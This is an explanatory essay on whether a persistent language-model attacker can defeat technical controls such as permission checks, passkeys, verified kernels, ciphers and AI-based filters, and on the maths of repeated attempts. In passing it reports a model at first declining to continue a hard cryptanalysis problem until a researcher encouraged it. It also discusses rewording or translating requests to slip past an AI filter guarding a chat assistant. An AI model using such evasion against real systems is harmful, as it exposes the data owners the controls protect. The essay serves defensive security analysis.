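# Can a language-model attacker get past a technical control by trying harder?

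## What is a technical control, and what does "trying harder" mean?

A technical control is a mechanism in software, hardware or a network that allows or blocks an action. Computer systems use these controls so that only the people allowed to see certain information can see it. For most of the history of computing, the attackers who tested these controls were people or fairly simple programs that people had written. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and can write both prose and commands, can now do much of the work of an attack itself. It can keep trying for as long as somebody pays for the computation, but how far it gets depends on the kind of control it faces.

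Suppose a company keeps its salary file on an internal server, and an outsider who wants the file uses a language model with a web browser and a command line to try to get it. The model reaches a login page that requires a user name and password and imposes a delay of a few seconds after each failed attempt. After login, a permission check compares the account making each request with a list of accounts allowed to open the salary file. The server also runs an administration service that would return any file on the disk, but the company has closed the service's port (the numbered address that directs network traffic to a particular program) to outside traffic. The company's public website has a chat assistant that can search documents on the server. The assistant's account can open all of them, so an AI filter reads each question first and blocks any that look like attempts to get private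 data.

### Four kinds of control

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *technical controls* as safeguards that an information system carries out mainly through its own hardware, software or firmware, unlike a guard in the lobby or a rule in the staff handbook. This definition covers everything discussed here, and is broad enough to include a log that only records who opened which file. Someone who wants the salary file first encounters a narrower group of controls, the mechanisms that allow or deny access.

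The company intends the permission check as a hard barrier, a control that refuses every unauthorised request, however many arrive, as long as its stated assumptions hold. The closed port is another hard barrier. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), security advice from the developer of the Claude models, recommends controls that hold even against an attacker with unlimited patience, such as credentials tied to a piece of hardware, tokens that expire, and "network paths that do not exist". Expiring tokens seem out of place on that list, because an ordinary stolen token works for whoever holds it until it expires, so expiry limits the damage from a theft without preventing it.

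The wait after each wrong password is friction, which makes an attack slower, more expensive or more tedious but leaves it possible. Anthropic puts rate limits in this group, along with extra hops between machines, codes sent by text message and services on non-standard ports. If the company had moved its administration service to an unusual port instead of closing the port, an attacker who looked for long enough would have found it.

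The password itself is a probabilistic protection, meaning that each attempt has some chance of success, in this case by guessing a secret value. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses the example of a four-letter password, which has 26 × 26 × 26 × 26 = 456,976 possible values. Someone who types one guess every ten seconds needs about 53 days to try them all, while a computer that tests a million a second needs less than half a second. Saltzer and Schroeder call the effort needed to get past a mechanism its "work factor", and they advise comparing it with the attacker's resources. The wait on the login page changes how many guesses fit into a day but not the odds of any single guess, so it is useful to distinguish friction from probabilistic protection even when one login page contains both.

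An operating system can load its core at a random place in memory so that an attacker does not know where it is. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical account of one of Anthropic's models, counts this technique as a hard barrier. Under the definitions above, it is a probabilistic protection, because an attacker can guess the location correctly. The disagreement is partly about wording, but the wording affects what one expects a thousand more attempts to achieve.

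The remaining type of control is the AI filter, in which a language model or another trained classifier makes the decision. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for guardrails that keep AI agents from taking harmful actions. It calls guardrails "symbolic" if they apply explicit rules and "neural" if they leave the judgement to a model. Symbolic guardrails can guarantee that certain actions never happen, whereas neural ones make them less likely. The paper's example is an airline agent that must not cancel a flight the passenger has already taken. If the rule is only in the agent's written instructions, the agent can still cancel the flight by mistake, but a few lines of code that run before the cancellation function could stop it every time.

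The attacker can influence the chance of getting past the model-based filter, because the filter's decision depends on how the attacker phrases the request. The filter could still be classed as a probabilistic protection, since each request has some chance of getting through. But it differs from a random password, which no phrasing makes easier to guess.

### How the attacker works

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an attacker when a person or program gives it tools and runs it in a loop. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) describes this loop for penetration testing, in which a system's owner agrees to an attack in order to find weak points. The agent executes an action, receives an observation, updates its internal state and selects the next action. (CTFs are capture-the-flag exercises, practice break-ins where the goal is to find a hidden string of text.)

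On the file server, the model might start by writing a command to fetch the login page. The surrounding program runs the command and adds the page to the text that the model works from. The model reads the page and writes a second command, perhaps one that submits a user name and password. The program adds the resulting error message to the text, so the model can take it into account when writing the third command. The same loop would work for looking up a software manual or questioning the chat assistant. More elaborate versions divide the work among several agents, with one scouting, one acting and one evaluating under a coordinator.

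The "internal state" in this description is mostly text. Usually the model's trained parameters stay fixed, and whatever it has found out about the server is in its context, the text it can read at one time. For example, the prompt of the language-model agent in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) contains its most recent actions and their outcomes, so that the model can avoid repeating a step that failed. Nothing carries over from one run to the next, so a new run of this kind of attacker has no record of earlier failures unless someone has saved the notes.

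Long runs have the opposite problem, because the text outgrows the context. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the UK AI Security Institute, used compaction to deal with this. Once the running text passed 130,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the software replaced the earlier part with a summary the model had written. The attack can then go on much longer, but the model loses whatever the summary left out.

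### What more effort can consist of

"Trying harder" covers several activities, and a control may be open to one of them and indifferent to the rest.

The easiest way to try harder is to reword the request. If the model asks the chat assistant outright for the salary file, the filter will probably block the question, but the model can ask again in another language or as part of a harmless-looking task. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes attackers who change a text's formatting, script or language to get past a classifier while keeping the meaning. The model can't reword its request to the permission check in this way, because the check receives only the name of an account and the name of a file, with no field for an explanation.

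A model can also reason longer within one attempt, meaning one complete try against a control, after which the attacker sees a result. Before submitting anything to a login page, for example, the model could spend an hour reading the login software's manual and working out which settings administrators tend to forget. The usual measure of this effort is test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task, counted in tokens. "The model thought for longer" can mean that it reasoned more before each step or that it took more steps. McFadyen and colleagues limited the two separately. They allowed up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning each time they called on the model for its next step, and set a limit for the whole run of between 5 and 30 million tokens in their main experiment and up to 100 million for a simulated attack on a network.

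Trying harder can also mean making more attempts. Attempts made in sequence can each draw on the result of the one before, but copies of a model working in parallel don't benefit from each other's failures unless a program passes the results along. In either case, extra attempts add little if they are nearly identical. Carlini and colleagues, who ran many copies of a model to search software for flaws, told each one to concentrate on a different file to make duplicate findings less likely. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers in one run, but a second model monitored the submissions and ended the run when three or more in a row amounted to the same answer.

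How much an attacker gains from a sequence of attempts depends on what the responses reveal. McFadyen and colleagues ran their main experiment in two conditions. In one, the model learned after each submission whether it was correct, and in the other it was told only that its answer had been saved. The login page resembles the first condition, since a wrong password produces an error and a right one opens the account. A filter that silently drops a question or gives a bland answer is closer to the second. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use the term "adaptive query adversary" for an attacker who submits many queries and uses the replies to improve them.

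McFadyen and colleagues use "serial" for one deep run and "parallel" for effort spread over several shallower ones. Their serial runs include the resubmissions, so a single long run can mix extended reasoning with hundreds of attempts. That suits a study of how computation affects test scores. For an attack on a control, it is better to divide a run each time an attempt returns a result, because the server's owner can count the attempts that reach the server but can't see the private reasoning between them.

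### Specified, built and deployed

The permission check consists of a rule, the code that enforces it and the current settings. The control as specified is the rule, such as "only accounts in the payroll group may open the salary file". The control as built is the code programmers wrote to enforce that rule. The control as deployed is that code on a particular server today, with whatever list of accounts the last administrator left in place.

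Each can fail while the others are sound. A rule that admits the payroll group is a poor one if the group includes every temporary contractor since 2019. Even if the rule and code are both good, the control won't work if somebody switched the check off during a repair and forgot to switch it back on. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang make a similar division when they define a vulnerability as a weakness in the design, implementation, integration or operation of a system. Carlini and colleagues use the term "logic bug" for code that does something other than what its specification or security model requires. For example, a login function should admit only authorised users, but a logic bug might let someone in without a password. Many logic bugs appear only in an edge condition, which is an unusual input, state or timing in which the control behaves differently from what its designer intended.

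The distinction also helps with guardrails whose code a language model has generated. Hong and colleagues put these on the neural side, because nobody can formally reason about a mechanism that depends on a model. That seems right for code that a model writes anew in the middle of a task, but too strict for code that a model wrote once and people then reviewed and froze. Frozen code of this simple kind gives the same answer to the same request every time, whoever wrote it. Doubting its author means doubting whether the control as built matches the control as specified.

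### Defeating a control and going round it

Saltzer and Schroeder's picture of protection still works well. Each protected object has an impenetrable wall around it, with a door and a guard who checks every visitor for something that only an authorised visitor would have. An attacker defeats the control if the guard opens the door to someone the rule excludes, and goes round it by reaching the object without the guard making a mistake.

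An attacker can get round the file server's permission check in several ways. Last month's backup may hold a copy of the salary file on a machine with no permission check. The chat assistant's account is on the list of permitted users, so if a clever question gets through the filter, the permission check correctly allows the request. The attacker has then defeated the filter and bypassed the check. A stolen password also bypasses the check, because the server treats the thief as a member of the payroll group. Saltzer and Schroeder ask how to establish whether a user called O'Hara could get at file X by any means. This requires checking whether O'Hara is on the list of permitted users, whether O'Hara can change the list, whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on.

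They also wrote that for many protection mechanisms a systematic attack may be logically impossible, so the effort can't be estimated by calculating a number of guesses. The attacker can only proceed indirectly, by waiting for a hardware fault or searching for an error in the implementation, and they thought it very difficult to estimate reliably how long either would take. A language model that can search through code for days directly affects the search for implementation errors, but has hardly any bearing on the logic of the check.

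### Two claims to test

One claim is that no amount of rewording, longer reasoning or further attempts helps an attacker get past a hard barrier. Stated this way, the claim is close to true by definition, since a control that gave way to the ten-thousandth request was never a hard barrier. Evidence can still settle whether the controls that engineers rely on as hard barriers behave like them once built and deployed. When one fails, evidence can also show whether the cause was a broken assumption, a way around the control, or the amount of effort. Only a failure caused by the amount of effort would count against the claim.

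The other claim is that persistence helps attackers get past imperfect controls. Carlini and colleagues made a cautious version of it on 7 April 2026. They wrote that mitigations, which make an existing software flaw harder to turn into a working attack, "may become considerably weaker" against attackers with models if their value comes mainly from friction. Anthropic's advice to security teams three days later was more definite, calling such measures "much less effective" against an adversary able to grind through the tedious steps. This claim could be false, or true only within narrow limits. Later attempts might repeat the mistakes of earlier ones, so that success levels off early, or the defending company might notice thousands of failed logins and cut the attacker off before persistence works.

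## Why can reasoning not change the answer of a sound check?

The permission check on the salary file uses only an account name and a file name, so it gives a patient attacker the same answer as a hasty one. This protects the file only if several conditions hold. Anyone who thinks a language model could get past such a check by thinking harder has to say which condition would fail.

### The argument

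A check is sound if five premises hold:

1. The decision depends only on facts that the attacker cannot forge.
2. Every route to the resource passes through the check.
3. The attacker cannot alter the check or its settings.
4. The check as built does what its specification requires.
5. The specification forbids everything the defender wants forbidden.

Suppose the model has gained access to a warehouse worker's account and requests the salary file. The check computes f(account, file, list) and returns a refusal. The model can attach a story about an audit, claim to be the finance director or send the request ten thousand times. None of this changes the inputs to f, so the result stays the same.

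The model needs a different input to get a different result. It can't pass itself off as another account (premise 1) or edit the list (premise 3), and requesting a different file won't get it the salary file. It also can't reach the salary file any other way (premise 2). Under the last two premises, the code must compute exactly f, and a refusal must be what the company wanted.

Most facts that an attacker "cannot forge" depend on a secret key, which someone could guess by luck. For logins meant to resist fake websites, NIST requires keys with at least 112 bits of strength, so a lucky guess is unlikely enough that engineers treat the chance as zero.

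### The reference monitor

Much of this argument dates from 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, worked out what that would require. He considered an attacker who already had an account on the machine and could write and run programs on it, which is close to the position of a language model with a command line.

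Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of permitted uses. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "write". Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely. Tamper-proofing is premise 3 of the argument, and running on every access is premise 2. Small size isn't itself a premise, but it is needed to establish premise 4, that the code does what it should.

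He then applied the requirements to a Honeywell system of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check didn't cover every access. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder used the name "complete mediation" for the principle that a system must check authority for every access to every object. They extended it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when people are tempted to switch protections off. They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering earlier results. If the company removes someone from the payroll group this morning, a server that still relies on yesterday's result will let that person in.

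Complete mediation also requires a foolproof way of identifying where each request comes from, which is premise 1. Anderson had left identification to measures outside the reference monitor, along with physical security, the protection of communication lines and the correct working of the hardware.

In Saltzer and Schroeder's simplest example, a hardware register holds two numbers, the lowest memory address a program may use and the length of its area. If the numbers are 5,000 and 1,000 and the program tries to use address 6,200, the hardware blocks it. Running longer doesn't change the result. The program would need new numbers in the register, and only a supervisor program can load them. The hardware keeps one bit that records whether the supervisor is in control, and a user's program can switch that bit on only by handing control to the supervisor at a fixed entry point.

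Some protections for AI agents now use the same design. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe monitors that suspend each action an agent proposes, work out its consequences, and check them against a policy before letting the action run. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that the attacker may influence everything the agent reads and may know the full policy, but can't bypass or disable the monitor or rewrite the policy. Their guarantees therefore depend on somebody else having made premises 2 and 3 true. When the policy depends on a classifier's output, such as whether a document is sensitive, they must also assume that the attacker can't influence the classifier's mistakes. That assumption is much bolder, because a classifier's input is often text that an attacker can write.

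### A login bound to the genuine site

Even a password that is hard to guess can be stolen if its owner types it in the wrong place. Saltzer and Schroeder described an intruder who diverts a user's connection to a computer that imitates the real one, collects the password, and ends the session with an unsurprising error message. The modern version, phishing, usually starts with an email and a fake login page. A language model can write that email well and keep writing new ones.

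A six-digit code from a phone doesn't stop phishing, because a fake site can pass the code straight to the real one. NIST therefore doesn't consider any login method phishing-resistant if the user types in a code.

W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the web standard behind the credentials known as passkeys, takes the decision away from the user. It works in two stages:

- When an employee registers, a phone, laptop or USB key creates a pair of mathematically linked keys for that one site. The private key stays under the device's protection, and the server stores the public key.
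- When the employee logs in, the server sends a fresh random number. The browser passes it to the device, the device asks the employee for consent and signs it with the private key, and the server uses the public key to verify the signature.

Suppose the model writes a flawless message posing as the IT department, and an employee follows its link to a perfect copy of the company's login page at another web address. The browser looks for a credential that belongs to that address and finds none, so the device has nothing to sign with, even if the employee is completely convinced. NIST's definition of phishing resistance requires the protocol to protect the secret "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". Replaying a recording of an earlier login also fails, because each login uses a different random number.

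The decision depends on who holds the private key and on which site the browser has connected to, and the email affects neither. NIST also recognises a stricter method, channel binding, which ties the signature to one encrypted connection. The method works even if the impostor has obtained a certificate in the real site's name.

The credential depends on more equipment than the permission check does. W3C makes the browser and the device jointly responsible for keeping each credential to its own site, so a browser tampered with by an attacker could break that restriction. PPC Land's *webauthn level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* reports that the August 2026 version of the standard also supports passkeys that work across a group of related addresses. An owner who uses this feature has to look after every address in the group.

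### A server with no route to the attacker

Now suppose the company moves the salary file to a machine in the payroll office that has no connection to any other network. The attacker's requests never reach that machine, so there is no guard to deceive. Saltzer and Schroeder call this complete isolation, meaning that no information or control can flow between compartments.

Almost everything then depends on premise 2, that no other route exists. Payroll staff have to get new figures onto the machine somehow, and if they use a memory stick, the stick is a route. So is a laptop that somebody plugs into the payroll machine and later connects to the office Wi-Fi. A model on the outside can't create these routes by reasoning about them, though it might work out that they probably exist.

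"No route" often means only that a router between two networks has a rule to drop all traffic. This is weaker than a missing cable, which has no code to get wrong, because it depends on correct software and an administrator who leaves the rule alone. But it is cheaper and may well be good enough. The rule also has to cover the right traffic. If it blocks incoming connections but lets the payroll machine fetch updates from the internet, anyone who controls the updates can use them to get in.

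### How the premises fail

"Cannot forge" in premise 1 has to mean that only the authorised person can present the fact, because a thief can present a stolen password without forging anything. Saltzer and Schroeder saw that physical cards had the same problem, because the card reader turns the card into a stream of bits that an intruder could imitate.

A passkey deals with most of this because it sends nothing reusable over the network, but it doesn't protect the session after login. Websites usually recognise a logged-in user by a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser sends with each request, and someone who steals the cookie can use the session until it expires. NIST accepts cookies for keeping a session going but not for proving who somebody is. The permission check may therefore rely on weaker evidence of identity than the login page did.

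Forgotten routes are harder to deal with because nobody knows to inspect them. The login page might require a passkey but let anyone who has lost their phone use a password instead, and the attacker will choose the password. The best defense is to have less to remember. If the server refuses everything except a short list of permitted connections, someone can read the list. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this approach, which they called fail-safe defaults, partly because its mistakes are easier to notice. A legitimate user locked out by a missing permission will complain, whereas an intruder let in by a missing prohibition won't report it.

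Premise 3 raises a different problem because someone must be able to change the settings, and that person, unlike the check, can be persuaded. A model that can't get past the permission check can write to the administrator, claiming that a payroll contractor starts on Monday and needs access. If the administrator believes the story and adds the account to the list, the check will correctly open the file under its new settings.

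The traditional remedy is separation of privilege, which requires two people to approve a change so that deceiving one of them is not enough. I think this is a weaker defense than the passkey, because the model can write to both people.

Requiring two approvals doubles the number of people the attacker has to deceive. This makes the attack harder but still possible, so it counts as friction under the definitions used so far. A company that wants more protection can reduce the number of people who can change the list and the ways a stranger can reach them.

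A wrong specification is the hardest failure to notice because every check works as designed. In *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance*, Sakimura (2025) argues that NIST's digital identity standard contains such an error. The standard grades logins by how much confidence they deserve. On Sakimura's reading, it lets a user who has logged in at the lowest grade add a new, higher-grade credential to the account. An attacker who has stolen only the weak credential could then add a strong one of their own, and every later check would accept the attacker, as specified.

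Inspecting the code wouldn't reveal a mismatch between the rule and what the organisation wanted, since the code is correct. Somebody has to compare the two, and Saltzer and Schroeder explain why that is difficult. Security has a negative aim, to prevent all unauthorised use, and to show that a rule achieves it, one must have anticipated every possible threat.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

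Faulty code is the failure that computer science has done most to address. Testing can show that a program has errors but not that it has none. Anderson made a similar point about the "tiger teams" that organisations asked to break into their own systems. If a team fails to break in, he wrote, the system's security remains unknown. A mathematical proof can establish more than testing can. The best-known example is the proof for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of memory.

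The seL4 proofs link the kernel's security properties to the binary instructions that the processor runs. One such property is that a program can't change another's data without authorisation. One proof shows that a detailed specification of the kernel has these properties, another that the code, written in the programming language C, does what the specification describes and nothing more, and a third that the binary matches the C code. A program called a proof assistant checks the first two proofs, and a set of automated tools handles the third. Not every version of the kernel has all three.

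For the code it covers, this supports premise 4 about as well as anything does. It also rules out whole families of common errors, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. A model would not find a buffer overflow in the verified code, however long it searched.

The record of the seL4 kernel is consistent with this. The project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the team completed the main proof in 2009, while people have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel over the same period. This is the project's own account, but the comparison is useful because the verified and unverified parts come from the same project and have had similar use.

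A compiler study quoted by the seL4 project comes closer to testing a persistent attacker. Compilers translate source code into machine instructions, and the researchers used an automated tool to search for translation errors. They spent about six years of processor time on CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. In its middle stages, they found none of the errors that had turned up in every other compiler they tested. This shows that an extensive search can fail against code with a proof, although the tool wasn't a language model and wasn't trying to break into anything.

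seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs leave out:

- About 340 lines of low-level assembly code on ARM processors, and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel up. People have reviewed these by hand.
- The hardware, which must work as the model predicts and be free of tampering.
- Devices that can write directly to memory without going through the processor. A faulty one could overwrite the kernel itself, which makes it a route around the check.
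- Timing. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover secrets that leak through how long an operation takes.

The list of assumptions can shrink. An earlier article on the project, *seL4*, also assumed a correct compiler, and the check on the binary code has since removed that assumption for some processors. But the list will always include a claim about physical equipment that no proof can establish.

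Two further limits matter more for an ordinary company. The security proofs hold only if the owner sets the system up as they require, so an owner who gives two supposedly isolated programs write access to each other loses the guarantee. The proofs also can't show that the specification matches what users wanted, so the seL4 developers still test verified code to find out whether the kernel behaves as they intended. An attacker who understands these limits would target the assumptions and the setup rather than the verified code. The defender can examine them too, with the advantage of having them in a written list.

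### When reasoning shows that a premise was false

The argument so far has treated the premises as fixed, but a model that thinks for long enough might discover that one of them was never true. This objection is serious, especially for cryptography, because the passkey and many other hard barriers depend on the belief that nobody can work out a private key from public information. For most of the algorithms in use, people believe this because many clever people have tried to do it and failed.

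Until recently there was some reason to think language models wouldn't add much here. In March 2026, *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* held that they could find errors in cryptographic code but couldn't attack the underlying mathematics.

Part of its evidence was that models can't simulate the scrambling steps of a hash function such as MD5, which reduces data to a short fingerprint. But a model with tools can write a program to do the scrambling, run experiments and reason about the results.

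Four months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two attacks on the mathematics itself, both found with Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers and a candidate in a NIST competition. HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the model found a symmetry in the lattice that experts had missed in more than two years of review. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computation, under a researcher who didn't specialize in lattices.

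The attack's effect on HAWK depends on the version. It recovers the private key of the smallest version, HAWK-256, in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server (SC Media, *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES*, 2026). HAWK-256 exists as a challenge for codebreakers, and no production system uses it. For HAWK-512, the cryptographer Aumasson estimates in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) that the attack reduces security from 128 bits to at most 108, and speculatively to as few as 81.

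Each bit doubles the work, so losing 20 bits cuts the work by a factor of about a million. At 108 bits the attack is still impractical, because a hypothetical machine performing a billion billion steps per second would need around ten million years. At 81 bits the same machine would need about four weeks. The speculative figure may turn out to be wrong, but whether the attack is practical depends on it.

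The other attack was on AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. The model removed one of the guesses an attacker has to make, which improved the best known attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack still requires the target to encrypt an impractical number of messages chosen by the attacker. Aumasson sees no threat to AES and suggests that the model's failure to find a stronger attack may be the more significant result.

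Anderson's warning about tiger teams applies to that negative result too, since one model's failure doesn't prove that the full cipher is safe. The failure is still some evidence of safety, because a cipher is a small, fixed and public target that people have been attacking for decades, and a new kind of attacker has now tried without breaking it. But it would be rash to assume that the next model will fail as well.

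A model can stop trying while it still has plenty of computation left. In the AES work, according to The Decoder, the model at first declined to go on because the problem was "just genuinely hard", and it looked for more creative approaches only after the researcher encouraged it. In the HAWK work, one agent tried to dismiss the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) uses the term "authority hallucination" for a related habit, in which a model gives up on a route because the literature describes it as blocked, even though the literature has shown only that one version of it is.

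A careless setting exposes one company, but *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) points out that a broken cryptographic algorithm undermines every system built on it at once, and possibly messages recorded years ago. This is a good reason to publish algorithms and let people and models attack them before anyone depends on them, as happened with HAWK.

None of this lets an attacker's reasoning change what a sound check returns. Suppose a company had used HAWK-256 to protect its payroll server. Before the discovery, the server would have accepted any request with a valid signature and refused the rest. After an attacker had recovered the private key, the server would still give any string of bits the same answer as before, but the attacker would now know which string to send. The company's check wasn't sound, though, because premise 1 had been false since the day the check was installed, and the company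 would have had no way of telling.

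## How much does each further attempt add?

Repeated attempts can't get an attacker past a sound check, but they help against a probabilistic protection, and a short formula gives the size of the gain.

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that 1 − p is the chance that it fails. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the next, then two failures in a row have a chance of (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n failures in a row have a chance of (1 − p)^n. The attacker needs only one success, so the chance of at least one in n attempts is

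1 − (1 − p)^n

If each question the model sends to the company's chat assistant has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, the chance of at least one success is 50% after 69 questions, 63% after 100, and 99% after 459.

Each further question adds less to the total chance of success. The first adds one percentage point, the hundredth adds 0.37 and the 459th adds 0.01. Each question still has a 1% chance of succeeding when the model asks it, but the hundredth matters only if the first 99 have all failed, which happens 37% of the time.

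Reducing p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, proportionately increases the number of attempts an attacker needs. Cutting p from 1% to 0.1% raises the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one success from 459 to 4,603. That many would wear out a person typing each question by hand, but a program might get through them overnight.

### When targets differ

The formula applies to one attacker and one target. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) states that the outcome varies randomly across repeated attempts, while the underlying probability stays the same. An attacker who tries many companies will face a different p at each, and averaging these values before using the formula gives the wrong answer.

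Suppose half of all companies have a protection with p = 2%, and the other half have a sound check with p = 0. The first attempt on a randomly chosen company still succeeds 1% of the time, as if every company had p = 1%. But the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on that company succeeds is now only 43%, and further attempts can never raise it above 50%. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which the better-protected half has a tiny p instead of p = 0.

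| Attempts on one target | Every target has p = 1% | Half 2%, half 0 | Half 2%, half 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 43% |
| 459 | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 50% | 82% |

The middle case levels off because the attacker runs out of companies that can be breached. A company with p = 2% has a 13% chance of surviving 100 attempts, while a company with p = 0 always survives. So only about one in eight of the surviving companies can be breached, and the next attempt on a randomly chosen survivor has a 0.23% chance of success. *The Retry Tax* (2026), which calculates the cost of repeated attempts, calls the tasks that remain at each stage the "survivor pool".

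*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) illustrates this effect with oil exploration, which took more and more drilling per barrel over a century. Geologists may have been getting better, but the oil that was easiest to find was found first. Similarly, if a language model's success rate falls over a long series of attempts, an observer could conclude that the model is running out of new approaches, when its chance against each remaining target has not changed.

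A curve that flattens may therefore show that some targets can't be breached, or only that they are very hard to breach. In the table, the last two columns agree to the nearest percentage point up to 459 attempts, and the difference becomes obvious only after tens of thousands. 100 attempts per target are too few to distinguish p = 0 from p = 0.001%. The many points on a smooth curve don't add much evidence, because researchers usually calculate them all from one batch of attempts, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such estimates aren't independent.

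Very hard targets can also produce a curve that keeps rising, but slowly. If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across targets, the average chance that n attempts all fail is 1/(n + 1). On average, 10% of targets remain unbroken after 9 attempts, 1% after 99, and 0.1% after 999, so each tenfold cut in failures takes about ten times as many attempts in total. If p were 1% for every target, every 229 further attempts would cut failures tenfold.

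*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports both patterns in the same data, which came from mathematics problems and attempts to make models answer harmful requests. On each individual problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the basic formula predicts. Averaged over all the problems, it fell more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. The paper also proves that the average follows this slower pattern only if enough of the problems have a chance of success close to zero.

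Switching to a different model may help less than expected, because different models tend to fail at the same points. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents eight independent attempts at each of 280 chains of programming requests. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures fell on the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with the 5.4% expected if the positions were unrelated. The weakest agent completed an average of 39% of chains per attempt. If all the chains had been equally hard, it would have completed about 98% of them within eight attempts, but even the best agent completed only 84% in that many.

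### Guessing a random secret

When the attacker is guessing a secret value, the number of possible values determines p. A key of 128 random bits has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who tests 10^12 keys a second would have to try half of them on average, which would take about 5 × 10^18 years, several hundred million times the age of the universe. A machine a million times faster would still need about 5 × 10^12 years.

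Each wrong guess at a fixed secret rules out a value, so the guesses aren't quite independent. If there are N possible values, the chance of success within n different guesses is n/N. Each new guess therefore adds 1/N, and success is certain by guess N.

Longer reasoning doesn't help an attacker guess a secret chosen at random, because every untried value is equally likely. But people choose passwords such as 123456, so NIST tells designers to consider blocking common ones. A model that has read an employee's social media posts might guess their password in far fewer tries than a program that works through the alphabet.

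A six-digit code has a million possible values. If the code is fixed and the server accepts 100 guesses a second, an attacker can try them all within 2.8 hours. If the server locks the account after five wrong guesses, the chance of success is five in a million, so the limit on attempts provides nearly all the protection. NIST chose its upper limit of 100 consecutive failures with six-digit codes in mind. That limit gives an attacker one chance in 10,000.

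A limit on guesses per account doesn't limit how many accounts an attacker can try, though. An attacker who makes five guesses on each of a million accounts can expect five successes, and has a 99.3% chance of at least one. That helps a great deal if any employee's login will do, but not if the attacker needs the login of one particular payroll officer.

### Sixteen random bits

An attacker who has found a flaw in a program often can't use it without knowing where a certain piece of code is in memory. Address randomisation hides that location by loading code at random places. It once used too few random bits, though many people in 2004 expected it to defeat such attacks.

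*On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham, Page and colleagues, 2004) tested this defence on a web server with a deliberately planted flaw. On the 32-bit computers of the time, the relevant part of memory had only 65,536 possible positions (16 bits of randomness). A wrong guess crashed the process handling the request, but the server replaced it with one that had the same memory layout. The attacker could therefore try the positions one by one, which takes 32,768 guesses on average. In ten trials, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds, with an average of 216 seconds.

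A defender can choose a new random layout after every crash, so that a wrong guess rules nothing out. Shacham and colleagues showed that this only doubles the work, as adding one random bit would. Each attempt becomes independent, with a 1/65,536 chance of success, so the average number needed rises from 32,768 to 65,536. The same reasoning applies to six-digit codes that change every half minute. A million guesses will hit a changing code 63% of the time, rather than always, as they would with a fixed code.

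Adding random bits helps much more. Four extra bits, about the most a 32-bit system could spare, would multiply the average attack time by 16, to just under an hour. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 bits available for randomization. At the speed of their attack, 40 bits would take about 115 years on average, and they ruled out such an attack because the victim would probably notice it.

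A critic of the experiment wrote in the *Dailydave mailing list archives* that the attacking machine seemed to be on the same local network as the server, and that the server accepted 150 connections at once, which other server programs would not. The critic added that delays over the internet would be about a hundred times longer. This is a fair objection to the figure of 216 seconds, but 16 bits would still be too few, because an attack a hundred times slower would take only about six hours.

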